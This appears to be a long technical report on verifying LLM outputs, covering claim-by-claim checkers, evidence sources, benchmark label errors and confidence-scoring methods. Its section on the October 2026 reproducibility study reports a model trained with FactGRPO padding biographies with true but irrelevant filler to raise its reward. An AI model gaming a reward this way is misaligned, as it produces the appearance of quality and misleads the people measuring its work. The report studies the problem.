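Leaving out the filter causes the opposite problem. One model in the October study, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. VeriScore credited it with true claims such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens." For the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions when Amatya and colleagues used an LLM to remove irrelevant claims. On the claims where two human annotators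 agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

In the second stage, the search may not find the page that would settle a claim. Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims from biographies against web search results and then against only the subject's Wikipedia article. This change in evidence alone lowered the untrained model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%, because Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

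This seems to conflict with an earlier paper, *FactAlign* (2024), which replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and found very little difference. But that experiment searched across Wikipedia, while the October study used one article per person. Its questions were also about well-known kinds of objects and topics, which an encyclopedia probably covers better than the details of a minor figure's career. A source therefore has to be tested for completeness on the kind of claim it will be used to check.

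The judge can accept a false claim even when it has the right page. Perplexity wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week. The passage names the same man, league and award series, so a judge that checks only whether the passage is related to the claim would accept it. Min and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's errors as a judge came from accepting facts that the evidence didn't support.

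VeriScore errs mostly in the other direction, by rejecting claims it should accept. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. On the claims where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The annotators agreed on just 78% of claims, so some are hard for anyone to judge. Still, a company can rely on VeriScore's acceptances much more than on its rejections.

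### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

Most rejected claims have no evidence against them. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. For almost all the rest, the results left at least part of the claim unaddressed. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and unsettled claims "unsupported".

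Combining the verdicts makes sense for ranking models, but it discards information that a gate needs. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) reports three separate verdicts for claims in encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. On subjects with a Wikipedia page, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The model's accuracy is therefore about 68% if unsettled claims count as failures and about 98% if they are excluded. In a small sample, a human annotator agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "unsettled" verdicts, so the gap is unlikely to come mainly from judging errors.

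Neither figure is the model's true accuracy, which depends on how many of the unsettled claims are correct. Contradicted and unsettled claims also need different handling. A contradicted opening date needs a correction, while an unsettled one needs another search or a phone call to the supplier.

Low scores can reflect limited evidence as much as errors in the text. Jafari and colleagues, who also checked claims against retrieved documents, measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini's biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT had scored 58.3% on biographies of the same people in another team's 2023 evaluation. GPT-4o-mini is the newer model, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams split the text into claims and what evidence they used.

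### The October 2026 reproducibility study

Developers use these scores to train models as well as to test them, so training can reward a model for exploiting the scores' faults. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published training methods that were supposed to make LLMs more factual, but could not fully reproduce the original results of any of them. They then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the results with those of the model without this training on 495 biographies, 253 general instructions and two sets of short questions.

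No method gave a substantial improvement. One, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but training had cut its average biography from 274 words to 3 and its recall from 47.2% to 1.9%. Another, FactGRPO, gained 0.017 in F1@K on biographies once the researchers had removed irrelevant claims, but this gain was no longer statistically significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

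FactGRPO also shows how training can go wrong. Its reward, the number that training tries to increase, rose with the share of supported claims but depended very little on relevance. A model could increase its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements, as in the answer about garden designers, and 36% of its biographies contained such filler.

The methods may still work, since the team trained each one only once, on a small model from 2024, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training. The stronger finding is that the choice of evidence, K and judge each changed the scores more than any training method did, so a claimed gain of a few points means little unless both models were scored with exactly the same checker.

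### Judging claim by claim or all at once

Splitting an answer into claims takes time and introduces errors. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) examines whether it helps by comparing four ways of judging an answer against a correct reference answer. The judge could split the answer and check each claim against the reference, assess the answer as a whole, split the reference and check whether the answer covers each part, or split both. Each of three datasets had 200 questions with two answers each, and the judge labelled every answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1, one of the judges.

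| What the judge splits | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | Questions with a list of answers (QAMPARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Nothing | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| The reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% |

The large gap on ASQA comes from incomplete answers. Half of the answers in that dataset contained only half of the reference, and Zhang labelled them partially supported. Every claim in such an answer can be true, so checking only those claims does not test for what is missing. GPT-4.1 identified 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used about 28% more tokens (the units of text that users pay for) than judging the answer whole.

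On misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, all four judges in the study did slightly better when the answer was split than when it was judged whole, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. Zhang built the test answers mechanically, and the complete ones were exact copies of the reference, which makes them easier to judge than real text. In a small check on 60 ASQA answers, Zhang labelled completeness by hand and less strictly, and splitting the answer then did better than judging it whole. The better design therefore depends on what the company wants to catch. Splitting the note makes sense for finding a false statement about a supplier, but to find out whether the note omits a lawsuit, the judge needs a list of what the note should cover.

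In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) try to avoid splitting sentences unnecessarily. Their software maps the connections between people, places, dates and other items in a sentence. The judge checks the sentence whole if the map is simple, but checks each connection if the map has long chains or separate parts. In the second case, the software runs a new search for any connections that remain unsettled. The judge always sees the original sentence, which reduces the risk of losing a "not" or an "until". They report better average results than existing methods across five models, on tests that include 5,020 sentences with human-checked claims.

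### How a checker's errors add up

Even a fairly accurate checker leaves a lot of work for people. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and a checker passes 10% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flags are false alarms, even though the checker correctly judges 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. True claims are nine times as common, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces as many flags as catching 90% of the false ones. If the writing model improves until only one claim in fifty is false, about 84% of the same checker's flags will be false alarms.

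Errors also build up over a long answer. If 10% of claims are false and the checker misses 10% of those, then 1% of all claims are false and unflagged. Assuming errors are independent, 88% of answers with 20 claims would contain at least one false claim. The checker reduces the share with an unflagged false claim to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Releasing only answers with no flags doesn't solve this. The company would release about 2% of its answers, because 20 claims produce 3.6 flags on average, and about 22% of those released would still contain a false claim. Removing the flagged claims and releasing the rest keeps far more of the text, but it also removes 1.8 true claims per answer.

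In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the search misses the one page about a small firm, a dozen claims about it may all be left unsettled. A judge that confuses two people with the same name will probably do so for every claim about them. When errors cluster like this, usually fewer answers contain a missed error, but those that do contain several. A company should therefore measure both the error rate per claim and the share of answers that contain a missed error.

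### Why retrieval before writing isn't verification

Many AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for documents and an LLM writes an answer based on them. This often reduces errors because the model no longer depends only on its memory. But RAG doesn't check the finished answer against the documents, and the model can still misread a passage, fill a gap from memory or join two facts that don't belong together.

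Perplexity could have scored 100% on its biographies by copying from the right Wikipedia pages, but it scored 71.5%. In one case, it wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, when Wikipedia gives November 2020. Its citations didn't indicate which sentences were right, since it attached them to 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those that Wikipedia didn't.

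Legal research tools that use RAG still hallucinate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran what they describe as the first preregistered test of such tools, fixing the design before they collected results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These rates were better than GPT-4's without the tools, but far from what the companies' marketing suggested. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters had written of avoiding hallucinations.

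Those figures describe products from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. But in the newer Princeton citation test described earlier, GPT-5 still missed some of the misused cases even though it could search legal databases. Access to the right documents helps with writing and checking, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will read them correctly.

Checking the claims in a finished text works best with a fresh search. Saeed and Razniewski searched for evidence using only the name of each article's subject, so that the article's wording couldn't influence what they found. A checker that rereads the writer's own documents can catch a misread date like Teixeira's, but not a poor choice of documents. If the AI system's note takes the opening year, 1998, from the supplier's website, checking the note against that website will confirm the date. A new search might find the newspaper profile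 that gives 2003.

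## When the authority is wrong, silent or not independent

If a supplier's website gives 1998 as the year the firm opened and a newspaper gives 2003, at least one of them seems to be wrong. A checker who relies on the wrong date will approve a false claim or reject a true one. Checking against a source can fail in five ways: the source can be wrong, out of date, incomplete, in conflict with another source, or derived from the same model or data as the output.

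### Wrong: errors in expert-built tests

AI benchmarks show how often careful experts get the ground truth wrong, because their developers and users have now audited several of them.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI funded the set and has exclusive access to part of it. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest group, the changes affected 19 of the original 50 problems.

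Epoch AI carried out this audit itself. In May, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, though the ranking stayed similar. The old version was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it understated how many problems each could solve.

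A company can't measure its agent's accuracy reliably if the labels it checks against are wrong. Suppose 5% of the company's labels on past invoices are wrong. An agent that judged every invoice correctly would score only 95%, so the company couldn't use those labels to confirm an accuracy of 98%.

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, describes a nonsensical formula in the first public sample problem and includes a reply from the problem's author confirming the mistake. Apparently nobody had reported it before.

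Coding benchmarks have similar faults. In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model must fix a reported problem in a real open-source project, and the fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

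The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the total is higher if any unaudited tasks are also flawed. Picking tasks this way also tends to miss the opposite fault, tests so lax that a bad fix passes, because a model would usually pass those tasks and they wouldn't be selected.

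OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports both faults in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, and five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. For 9.4% of the 731 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. When tests decide which work is released, lax tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones, because releasing bad work is worse than delaying good work.

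OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, yet the best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks. If both figures are right, that model passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

### Out of date: a retracted recommendation

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later that year, it retracted the recommendation because of its second audit. If an AI assistant now answers that OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, a checker who opens OpenAI's February announcement will find a passage that supports the answer, even though the answer is no longer true.

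Looking for a later statement from the same source would catch this. Other sources can also give a warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. How recent a source must be depends on the claim. A ten-year-old article may be fine for checking the year a firm opened, but a company should confirm bank details on the day it pays.

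Evidence can also stop applying without being changed or withdrawn. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current situation. His example is a trading agent that passed its tests under certain assumptions about market volatility. After a severe market shock, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone.

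### Incomplete: missing pages and missing measurements

A source can be silent about a claim because it doesn't cover the subject. Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia had pages for only 56.7% of the subjects that LLMs chose to write about. They checked claims about the other subjects against 133 selected websites, and where these had usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims. A checker that treated claims as false whenever their subject had no Wikipedia page would have rejected these supported claims.

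Gaps are harder to notice when a source returns plenty of data. Drug designers use docking software to predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. The software proposes many positions, called poses, and ranks them, but it often puts the wrong one first. In *AgenticPosesRanker*, Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill (2026) gave GPT-5 measurements of each pose from standard tools, such as how strained the molecule was and how deeply it sat in the protein. GPT-5 picked one pose as the best and stated how much weight it had given each measurement. The researchers compared its choice with the molecule's real position, known from a crystal structure that GPT-5 never saw.

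GPT-5 chose correctly in five of ten cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 23.7% to 76.3%. Random choice would have got about 8% right, so the measurements helped. But all five wrong choices were more than 3 angstroms from the real position, beyond the usual limit of 2 angstroms for a good prediction.

The weight GPT-5 said it gave each measurement closely matched how far the chosen pose stood out on that measurement (median rank correlation 0.83). The match was similar in the right and wrong cases, so Khiari and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to what the tools failed to measure. One known weakness is that the depth tool can count an atom as buried when only the molecule's own atoms cover it.

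An expert could confirm that GPT-5's explanation matched the data and still accept a wrong pose. Confidence based on these measurements would also be a poor guide when the wrong pose scores better on them, because it would reflect those scores. Ten cases can show that this happens, but they are too few to estimate how often.

### In conflict: two reviews of the same tasks

OpenAI had two groups review the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark), and engineers found 249 (34%). An outside audit of the whole benchmark, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%.

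Part of this disagreement is probably about definitions. A task with lax tests counts as broken under OpenAI's standard, but not as unsolvable, because a model can still solve it. A checker should therefore first ask whether two sources describe the same thing. The supplier's website might date the business from when the founder started making chairs at home, and the newspaper from when the workshop opened.

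If the sources really disagree, a compromise can make sense for an estimate, and OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the results of its two reviews. But if one source gives an opening date of 1998 and the other 2003, neither supports a date halfway between them. If the company hasn't decided which source settles that kind of claim, the checker should report both answers and leave the claim unsettled.

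### Not independent: when the answer was in the training data

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, which AI developers often use to train their models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized content. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

Remembering a project helps a model most when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Passing those tests showed that the model remembered the project, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would fix code it had never seen.

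Memorising a source does no harm to a factual answer if the source is right. But if a model learned a wrong year from a supplier's website in training, its answer would pass a check against that website, just as if it had copied the year directly. The answer and the source were even more closely connected in Mata v. Avianca, where the lawyers submitted ChatGPT's own copies of cases it had invented.

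It can be hard to see that two sources share an origin. Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia from xAI, which has not explained how it produces the articles. Saeed and Razniewski cite a study that scored the similarity of Grokipedia's wording to Wikipedia's at 0.46 to 0.49, where 1 is the highest possible score. Articles that LLMs wrote from memory scored 0.256. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grokipedia partly rewrites Wikipedia. If so, anyone who confirms a Grokipedia claim on Wikipedia may be consulting the same source twice. To avoid this problem in their own web searches for further evidence, the two researchers blocked Wikipedia and sites that copy it.

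### Why a fallible source can still help

A source with errors can still catch many of a model's mistakes, as long as the two tend to be wrong about different things. In Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, for example, AI tools found errors that the expert vetting had missed. The tools were fallible, so people reviewed what they flagged.

An invented example shows how much independence matters. The checker from the previous section, which passes 10% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones, reviews 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A second checker with the same error rates is then added, and a claim is released only if both pass it.

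| Checkers | False claims released | True claims released | Share of released claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Two, with independent errors | 1 | 729 | 0.1% |
| Two, with half of each checker's errors shared | About 5 | About 767 | 0.7% |
| Two, with identical errors | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

For any false claim, the chance that both checkers miss it is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

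If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 10%, and the company pays for a second check that adds no protection.

Independence can matter more than accuracy. A second checker that misses 30% of false claims, independently of the first, would leave three false claims in the batch, while one that misses 10%, but always the same ones as the first, would leave ten. However, the independent pair in the table holds back 81 more true claims than one checker does, because each checker raises its own false alarms.

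Developers should measure how often two checkers miss the same errors, because products with different names may use the same model or search engine. They can run both checkers on claims already known to be false and count how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches. This requires many labelled cases, since a first checker that misses 10% of false claims would give only about ten misses to examine per 100 claims. Two LLMs reading the same web page probably share many errors, more than an LLM reading an invoice would share with a bank's account records.

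### Questions that no authority can settle

Some claims have no authority to check them against, at least not yet. If the AI system's note predicts that the supplier will still be in business next June, no register can confirm it today. The company can check the facts behind the forecast, such as the supplier's latest accounts. It can also record many such forecasts as probabilities and later compare them with what happens.

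Contested judgements may never get an agreed answer. People who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether a supplier treats its workers fairly. A company can give a manager the final decision, which settles what the company will do but doesn't prove the manager is right. It can also ask the AI system to replace the judgement with a claim someone can check, such as "the supplier pays above the minimum wage".

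Experts can settle many new findings, but they need time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade new proofs by AI models. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The graders accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, but some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

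A checker should mark all of these claims as unsettled. If it keeps searching for a page that supports a claim, it will often find one, especially if the claim is a popular opinion.

### What a check should record

A "supported" result is hard to review later if the reviewer doesn't know what supported it. In the invented record below, the company has checked the price on the £5,000 invoice for 40 chairs.

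| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Purchasing database | A check against the invoice itself would only repeat the supplier's figures |
| Version | Order 4471, revision 3 | Revision 2 was for 30 chairs |
| Date | Revised on 2 September, read on 6 October | If someone revises the order after 6 October, the company must check again |
| Scope | Orders from the London office only | "Not found" would mean nothing for an order from another office |
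| Passage | "40 chairs at £125 each" | A clerk can confirm the reading in seconds |

When a source repeats a fact from elsewhere, the record should also include where the source got it, because two articles based on the same press release count as one source. For benchmarks, it should include the version. A FrontierMath score from May 2026 isn't directly comparable to one from July, because Epoch AI changed the problems in between.

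Records like these also make it possible to find decisions that relied on a source that has since changed. In Shajari's design, software tracks which evidence supports each of an agent's permissions and gives the permissions a new version number whenever they change. Suppose a trading agent queues an order under version 41, and new evidence then lowers its trading limit, which creates version 42. The last check before the trade rejects the order because its version is out of date. Shajari tested the design only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker, so it is unclear how well it would work elsewhere.

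## How confidence scores are produced

When no source can settle a claim, or checking every claim would cost too much, developers often rely on a confidence score. Suppose the company asks an LLM when its chair supplier opened, and the model answers, "The firm opened in 1998." Software can assign that answer a confidence score in at least seven ways.

| Score | What goes in | Access needed | Extra cost | What the number measures directly |
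|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | The probability of each token in the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none | How expected the wording was |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number | Text only | None, or one short call | Which number the model writes |
| P(True) | The question, the answer and "true or false?" | Token probabilities | One short call | The model's verdict on its own answer |
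| Separate judge | The question and the answer | Text only | One call to another model | Another model's opinion |
| Agreement | Many answers to the same question | Text only | One full answer per sample | How stable the answer is |
| Semantic entropy | The same samples, grouped by meaning | Text only, or token probabilities for the full version | The samples plus comparisons between them | How stable the meaning is |
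| Trained probe | The model's internal state | Internal states and labelled answers | Labelling at the start, then almost none | Resemblance to answers marked right in training |

Many companies can reach an LLM only through its developer's service. If the service returns only text, they can't use scoring methods that need token probabilities or internal states. These made up 16 of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared.

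None of these scores measures truth. How well each one discriminates between right and wrong answers depends on the model and the task.

### Token probabilities

An LLM builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so developers usually average the logarithms instead:

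c = exp( (1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) )

Here x is the prompt, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and yᵢ is the token in position i. The exponential turns the average back into a number between 0 and 1. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar note in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

Suppose "The firm opened in 1998." has six tokens, counting the full stop. The model gives the year a probability of 0.30 and each of the others 0.99. The product is about 0.29, but the score, their geometric mean, is 0.81 because the five easy tokens outweigh the year, the only one that matters. A developer can avoid this by averaging over the year alone. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over only the short answer instead of the model's full output, the score's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a randomly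 chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model may split probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Each sentence then gets a lower probability, although there is no uncertainty about the city.

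### Asking the model about its own answer

The simplest score is a number the model itself writes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which contains the question, the model's full answer, and an instruction to rate confidence from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Software then divides the number by 100.

Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but that number is also generated text, and the model may write the same one nearly every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models vary more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) found that the most accurate of 15 leading models was not the best calibrated.

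Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True), which replaces the written number with a token probability. The software shows the model a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". It can take any value between 0 and 1, even if the model would write "95" whenever someone asked for a number.

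P(True) depends heavily on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without solved examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and worked maths problems than for short answers.

The model may have trouble recognising its own mistakes because the same gaps in its training affect both its answer and its judgement of that answer. In the same experiments, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) makes the related point that self-judging adds the uncertainty of the judgement to the uncertainty of the answer.

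### Asking another model

A developer can send the question and answer to a separate judging model and ask for a probability that the answer is correct. This method needs only text, and a stronger judge may have information that the first model lacks.

The LLM judges in earlier sections compared claims with retrieved evidence, but a judge that produces a confidence score may have only its training to rely on. If many websites give the same wrong opening year for the supplier, the judge may have learned that year too and give the answer a score of 0.95. If the judge disagrees with the answer, the company still has no evidence to show which is right. Judges can also score answers higher for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as having generated the text themselves.

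### Agreement and semantic entropy

LLMs usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Software can ask the question K times and count how often the most common answer appears. If it appears n times, the agreement score is n/K. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that researchers introduced this kind of voting to make answers more accurate and later began using the size of the majority as a confidence score.

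Counting is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. In ordinary prose, "1998" and "It opened in 1998" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues therefore proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread across different meanings. The software first samples several answers. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, it calculates the entropy of the groups:

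SE = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the probability of the meaning shared by group c. In the full version, p(c) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also describe a discrete version, in which p(c) is the share of samples in the group. This version needs only the text of the answers, and they report that it performs about as well.

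Here are ten invented samples for the question about the supplier.

| Meaning | Samples | Number | p(c) | −p(c) × ln p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1998 | "1998"; "In 1998"; "It opened in 1998"; "The firm opened in 1998"; "The year was 1998"; "They opened in 1998" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| It opened in 2003 | "2003"; "In 2003"; "It opened in 2003" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| It opened in 2001 | "It opened in 2001" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

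The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would have been 0 if all ten samples had meant the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had meant something different. Counting exact strings would also have given 2.30, because no two samples are worded identically.

Entropy measures uncertainty, so it has to be inverted before a gate can use it as a confidence score. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a conversion that gives 1 when the entropy is zero and falls smoothly towards 0 as the entropy grows. One formula with that shape, e^(−SE), where SE is the entropy, would convert an entropy of 0.90 to a score of 0.41. That score can be read as a 41% chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated.

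Sampling is the main cost. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question, so the company would pay for about ten extra answers each time. To group the samples, the software compares each new one with one member of each existing group, which can take fewer than the 45 comparisons needed to check every pair. A small model can make these comparisons.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The sampled answers were either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer as uncertain. Whether the exact day matters depends on the question, so a company may need to test the grouping on its own kind of answers.

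### Trained probes

As it processes text, an LLM represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. A probe is a small formula that developers train to predict from this state whether an answer is correct. A linear probe has the form:

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the internal state after rescaling, w contains a weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any result to a number between 0 and 1. If the state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights 0.8 and −1.0 and a constant of 0.3, the sum would be 0.96 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.76, and the score would be 0.85. In the small model that Alves and Vermeersch used, the state has 2,304 numbers. Their probe reads it at the last token, the only position with access to the whole prompt and answer.

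Training software adjusts the probe's weights until answers that someone marked right tend to score near 1 and those marked wrong near 0.

Kadavath and colleagues tried an early relative of this method, called P(IK), for "I know". Before a model writes anything, P(IK) predicts whether it will answer a question correctly. They retrained the whole model along with the predictor, rather than training only a linear probe. After training on trivia alone, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. When they added story completion and two other tasks to the training, the story-completion AUROC rose to 0.853. A probe trained on invoices may therefore not work on contracts.

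### Similarity scores from search

Some products show a number that looks like a confidence score but comes from the search step. Search software often turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's. If the closeness is 0.92, a product might display "92% match" beside the answer.

A similarity score measures how alike the question and the retrieved passage are. "The firm opened in 1998" and "The firm opened in 2003" would both score high for a question about when the firm opened, though at most one is right. The software calculates the score before the LLM writes its answer, so a score of 92% would stay at 92% even if the model misread the passage. A low score can still be a useful sign that the search found nothing relevant.

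### How the methods rank

Published comparisons differ on which score is best. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets in 2024. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a trained probe. But in the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, a probe came first with 0.88, ahead of token probability (0.80), a judge (0.72) and stated confidence (0.57).

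Two differences probably explain much of why the probe ranked differently in the two experiments. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 400 questions per question set, while Alves and Vermeersch trained on about 75,000. Farquhar's team also made the models answer from memory, while most questions in the later experiment came with a passage containing the answer. Alves and Vermeersch left out the sampling methods because of the computation they require, so their result doesn't show that a probe beats semantic entropy.

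The ranking of methods can change even within one field. Ren and colleagues tested their 27 methods on medical diagnosis, giving the models between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. Some methods based on asking the model did better than the rest on two sets of doctor–patient dialogues, but on cases from medical exams they did markedly worse than methods based on token probabilities and agreement.

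For long text, agreement between samples seems to be a better basis for confidence scores than token probabilities. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) scored individual claims in biographies. A score based on how many of the other samples supported each claim had an average AUROC of 0.833 across six models, while three scores based on token probabilities averaged between 0.620 and 0.651. One reason may be that a biography contains many tokens unrelated to any particular claim.

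Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions and found that none was clearly best, because the margins of error were wider than the differences in performance. A company choosing a score should test the candidates on its own labelled cases, since a ranking from someone else's task may not apply to its own.

Ren and colleagues also developed a different method, MedConf. It retrieves medical knowledge about the proposed diagnosis, lists which expected symptoms the patient has, which are missing and which facts contradict the diagnosis, and combines these into a score. On one dataset, with one model, its AUROC was on average 0.129 higher than those of the 27 existing methods. The score still comes from an LLM's reading of the evidence, but a doctor can inspect the symptoms it is based on.

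### Ten copies of the same mistake

Suppose a supplier opened in 2003, but its website lists 1998 and the LLM learned that date in training. If asked ten times, the model answers "1998" every time. This wrong answer gets the best possible scores, 100% agreement and a semantic entropy of 0.

The ten samples all come from the same model, so they are like the two checkers with identical errors in the previous section.

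Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. Repeated sampling exposes this kind of error but misses a misconception that the model repeats every time, which Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy is not meant to catch.

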